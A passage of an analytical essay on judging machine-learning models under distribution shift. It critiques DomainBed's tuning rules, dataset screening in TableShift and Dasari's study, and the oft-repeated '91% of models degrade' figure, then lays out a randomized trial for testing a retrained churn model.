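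The result with target tuning shows that IRM can learn to rely less on colour with the right settings. But nobody could have known which settings to use without outcomes from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings, and they ask researchers to identify any results that depend on target tuning.

No method improved on ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. ERM also beat the best earlier results on four standard datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. Some earlier reports of progress may therefore have relied on weak versions of ERM. The other methods might have gained from the same changes, so ERM's higher scores do not refute those reports.

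Later papers questioned tuning on validation data from the training domains, the alternative to tuning on target data. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that DomainBed may understate how well some methods perform. If colour predicts the label in the training domains, validation rows from those domains favour models that rely on colour, and these models fail when the relation reverses. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps DomainBed's rule because it prevents leaks, but doubts that it is the best guide to performance on new data. The paper also describes a less obvious leak of group labels. Researchers tune some methods that supposedly don't need these labels by accuracy on the worst group, which can't be computed without them.

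Validating on each training domain in turn, with that domain held out of training, did worse than validating on rows from all of them. This is weak evidence against the method for business data, because about 2.5 of the 3.2 points that ERM lost on average came from Colored MNIST, an image dataset.

For data with dates, analysts can avoid target tuning by dividing the history into three consecutive periods. They train on the first, choose settings on the second and use the third for one final comparison. If they change a setting after seeing the third period's results, they need a new final period. The retraining studies by Simonetto and colleagues and by Rahman and Tabassum both lacked such a period.

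### How researchers choose datasets

TableShift can't show how often models lose performance, because Gardner and colleagues admitted only tasks with a statistically significant gap.

Selecting for significance also exaggerates small gaps. Suppose many tasks have a true gap of 1 point and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point. Only measured gaps above about 2 points are significant, and those gaps will average 2.5 points. This should matter for only a few of TableShift's tasks, such as predicting the length of intensive-care stays, where the gap was 3.39 points with a standard error of 1.5. Most of the other gaps are many times their standard errors.

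Dasari screened datasets even more strictly. The task had to be learnable, the data had to change over time, and the change had to harm a model in at least three different streams. Three of five real datasets failed this screening. In the wind-farm data, the years with enough positive cases were too close together to build several contrasting streams. A pump-sensor task was so easy that accuracy stayed above 99.97% even after Dasari injected a shift.

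The third rejected dataset, IEEE-CIS, is the most interesting for business use. It has 590,000 card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and 428 features. Between the first and second half of the data, 190 features had shifted according to a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with p < 0.001, compared with less than one expected by chance. But the models did not consistently lose performance. Many of the shifts may have been trivial, because if the test used all the transactions, a gap of only half a percentage point between the two distributions would have been enough for p < 0.001. ADWIN, which monitors errors instead of features, also performed badly, with false alarms using up its allowance in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

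Excluding such a dataset makes sense in a study of how policies recover after a harmful shift. But fraud detection is an ordinary business task, and never retraining might have been the best policy here. A firm therefore can't use Dasari's accuracy figures to estimate how much it would gain from retraining. Dasari suspects that a rejection rate of three in five is typical, which is possible, but with five datasets the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 15% to 95%.

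*Beyond IID* selected datasets that represent realistic applications and did not require them to show a loss of performance. This makes its results more relevant to choosing which model to try first. The 142 datasets are still not a random sample of business problems, because the curators had to judge what was realistic. About half of the datasets had only one reviewer.

### Where the 91% figure comes from

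Software companies often claim that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time. The figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 US airports, next-day closing prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and next-day temperature and humidity in Basel. Vela and colleagues paired each dataset with four types of model, giving 128 pairs.

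For each pair, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they trained a model on one year of data, picked a random later date, and divided the model's mean squared error at that date by its error at launch. They report "temporal model degradation" in 91% of the pairs.

Vela and colleagues don't state how large an increase in error had to be to count as degradation. Their examples of gradual degradation include two models whose errors they say remained virtually unchanged for several years.

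The 128 pairs are also not a sample of models that firms use. All of them involve predicting numbers, so they include no yes-or-no tasks like churn, default or fraud. Vela and colleagues kept only pairs with a good initial fit and datasets without abrupt changes in the outcome. Excluding abrupt changes should have made degradation rarer, while requiring a good initial fit may have made it slightly more common, because some good initial scores are partly luck.

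The pairs are also not independent, because four models share each dataset, the stocks share a market, and the airports share airlines and weather. The number of independent shifts is unknown but must be far below 128.

A model's error can rise even if the model is not stale. If a stock's price doubles and the model's percentage errors stay the same, its squared error quadruples. Vela and colleagues compared each model's later error with its error at launch, but not with the error of a newly trained model on the same later days.

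The study does support the narrower conclusion that frozen models can lose accuracy without any abrupt change in the outcome, and that the choice of model can matter a great deal. On one dataset, a linear model's error barely changed, while a neural network's error began to grow sharply after a year. The study doesn't establish that 91% of models used in business degrade, or that retraining would help those that do.

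The claim became broader as companies repeated it. NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) generalizes in its headline, but its first sentence correctly refers to the models in one experiment. Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* presents the figure as the study's finding about models in general. Statsig's *Model performance regression* (2025) cites NannyML for the 91%, then cites a peer-reviewed study "in Nature" as showing the same pattern. Both citations refer to the same experiment, which appeared in *Scientific Reports*, a different journal from the same publisher. All three companies sell or develop tools for testing or monitoring software.

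### Four designs and the questions they answer

An experiment can be fair and still answer a different question from the one a firm has.

| Design | Procedure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Injected drift | Change the data in a known way | How does a method respond to this particular change? |
| Historical replay | Run a method on old records in order of time | How well would it have predicted the recorded outcomes? |
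| Shadow deployment | Score current cases with a new model, but keep acting on the old one | How well does the new model predict now, with real data feeds and delays? |
| Randomized trial | Let chance decide which model's scores the firm acts on for each customer | What changes if the firm uses one model instead of the other? |

When researchers inject drift into a dataset, they know exactly what changed and when, so they can tell whether a method detected the change and recovered from it. The results may not carry over to natural shifts, even if the underlying records are real, like Dasari's loan and network data.

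*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* recommends increasing an artificial shift step by step to find the point where performance collapses. Analysts might give more weight to some customer segments, hide some features or change the rule that produces the outcomes. To measure the size of each shift, the commentary suggests the proxy A-distance:

d = 2(1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the error rate of a classifier that tries to tell original rows from altered ones. The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it makes no mistakes. Like the input detectors described earlier, the distance misses pure concept shift.

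Historical replay tests models on shifts that occurred naturally, and it can cover several years of data in an afternoon. But the recorded outcomes partly depend on what the firm did at the time. Suppose that 60% of a group of a retailer's customers would leave if they received no voucher, and 30% would leave if they received one. The old model rated these customers as high risk, so the retailer sent them vouchers, and 30% left. In a replay, a new model that predicts 30% for the group scores better than one that predicts 60%. If the retailer then deploys the new model and sends the vouchers to other customers instead, 60% of this group will leave.

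Replay also misses a model's effect on later training data. If the retailer had used a different model in March, different customers would have received vouchers, and the model trained on their outcomes a year later would also have differed. In a replay, every policy learns from the same recorded outcomes. This is harmless if predictions can't affect outcomes, as with the temperature in Basel, but it is a serious limitation for churn and lending.

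Shadow deployment has the same limitation because the firm still acts on the old model. But it does test the new model on live data feeds, which can reveal that a feature that looked useful in old records arrives too late for the prediction.

Only a randomized trial shows what happens when the firm acts on the new model. Random assignment makes the two groups of customers similar on average, in both recorded and unrecorded ways. If the models are retrained during the trial, each should use data only from its own group. Otherwise each model learns from the results of the other's decisions, and the trial no longer compares two separate policies. Even a large trial tests the models only under the conditions in which it takes place.

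### Why a better month after retraining proves little

Many firms judge retraining by comparing a model's performance before and after, which can be misleading because performance can also change without retraining. In the churn data from *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, the old network's AUROC rose from 0.617 in December 2013 to 0.666 in February 2014 without retraining. If the company had retrained the model on New Year's Day and this had made no difference, a before-and-after comparison would have led it to attribute the 0.049 increase to retraining.

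Retraining that helps can also look like a failure. The old network's AUROC fell from 0.733 in September to 0.631 in October. If retraining on 1 October had prevented half of this loss, AUROC would still have fallen.

Firms that retrain after an alarm are especially likely to see an improvement, because an alarm often follows an unusually bad month and the next month is usually better whatever the firm does. To measure whether retraining improved the predictions, the firm should keep the old model running in the background and compare both models on the same new customers. To measure whether retraining improved the business result, the firm needs a randomized trial.

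### A trial for a firm with delayed outcomes

Suppose a retailer has retrained its churn model and wants to know whether the new version keeps more customers. Each version would send vouchers to the 20% of new customers with the highest predicted risk. The versions agree on 15% of customers who should get a voucher and 75% who should not. Another 5% would get one only under the new version, and the remaining 5% only under the old one. A sound trial could work as follows:

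1. Before starting, write down the main outcome (churn within a year), the number of customers and the date of the analysis.
2. Score every customer with both versions 30 days after the first purchase. If the versions agree, follow their shared decision.
3. If they disagree, choose at random which version to follow. Record both scores, the choice and whether the customer received a voucher.
4. Leave both versions unchanged until enough customers have joined the trial.
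5. Wait until the year is over for the last of these customers. Then compare everyone assigned to the new version with everyone assigned to the old one, whether or not they used a voucher.

Both versions send the same number of vouchers on average, so the retailer will not mistake the effect of sending more vouchers for better targeting. The retailer can use purchases in the first 60 days to stop the trial if the new version is clearly doing harm, but not to conclude that the new version is better.

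The trial can be much smaller if the retailer randomizes only the customers on whom the two versions disagree. Suppose vouchers lower churn by 10 points among customers whom only the new version selects and by 4 points among those whom only the old version selects. If the two groups are the same size, following the new version lowers churn across both by 3 points more than following the old one. With a churn rate of about 30% in these groups, the retailer needs roughly 3,700 such customers per version for an 80% chance of a significant result. Because the versions disagree on one customer in ten, it has to score about 74,000 customers to find the 7,400 it needs. If it randomized all customers instead, the difference would shrink to 0.3 points and the trial would need about 730,000 customers.

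A retailer with 17,000 new customers a month would enroll enough customers for the trial in a little over four months and have the result about a year later. Unlike a replay of the retailer's old records, the trial would also measure how much the vouchers help the customers on whom the versions disagree, because chance decides which of those customers receive one.

The result applies to one retraining and to customers who joined in those months. To judge a policy of retraining every six months, the retailer could repeat the trial at each retraining, comparing the new version with the previous one. If the new version did better in six consecutive trials, and the shifts between versions were unrelated, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.031. Six trials would take about four years, so most firms will have to combine one or two trials with replays of earlier shifts.
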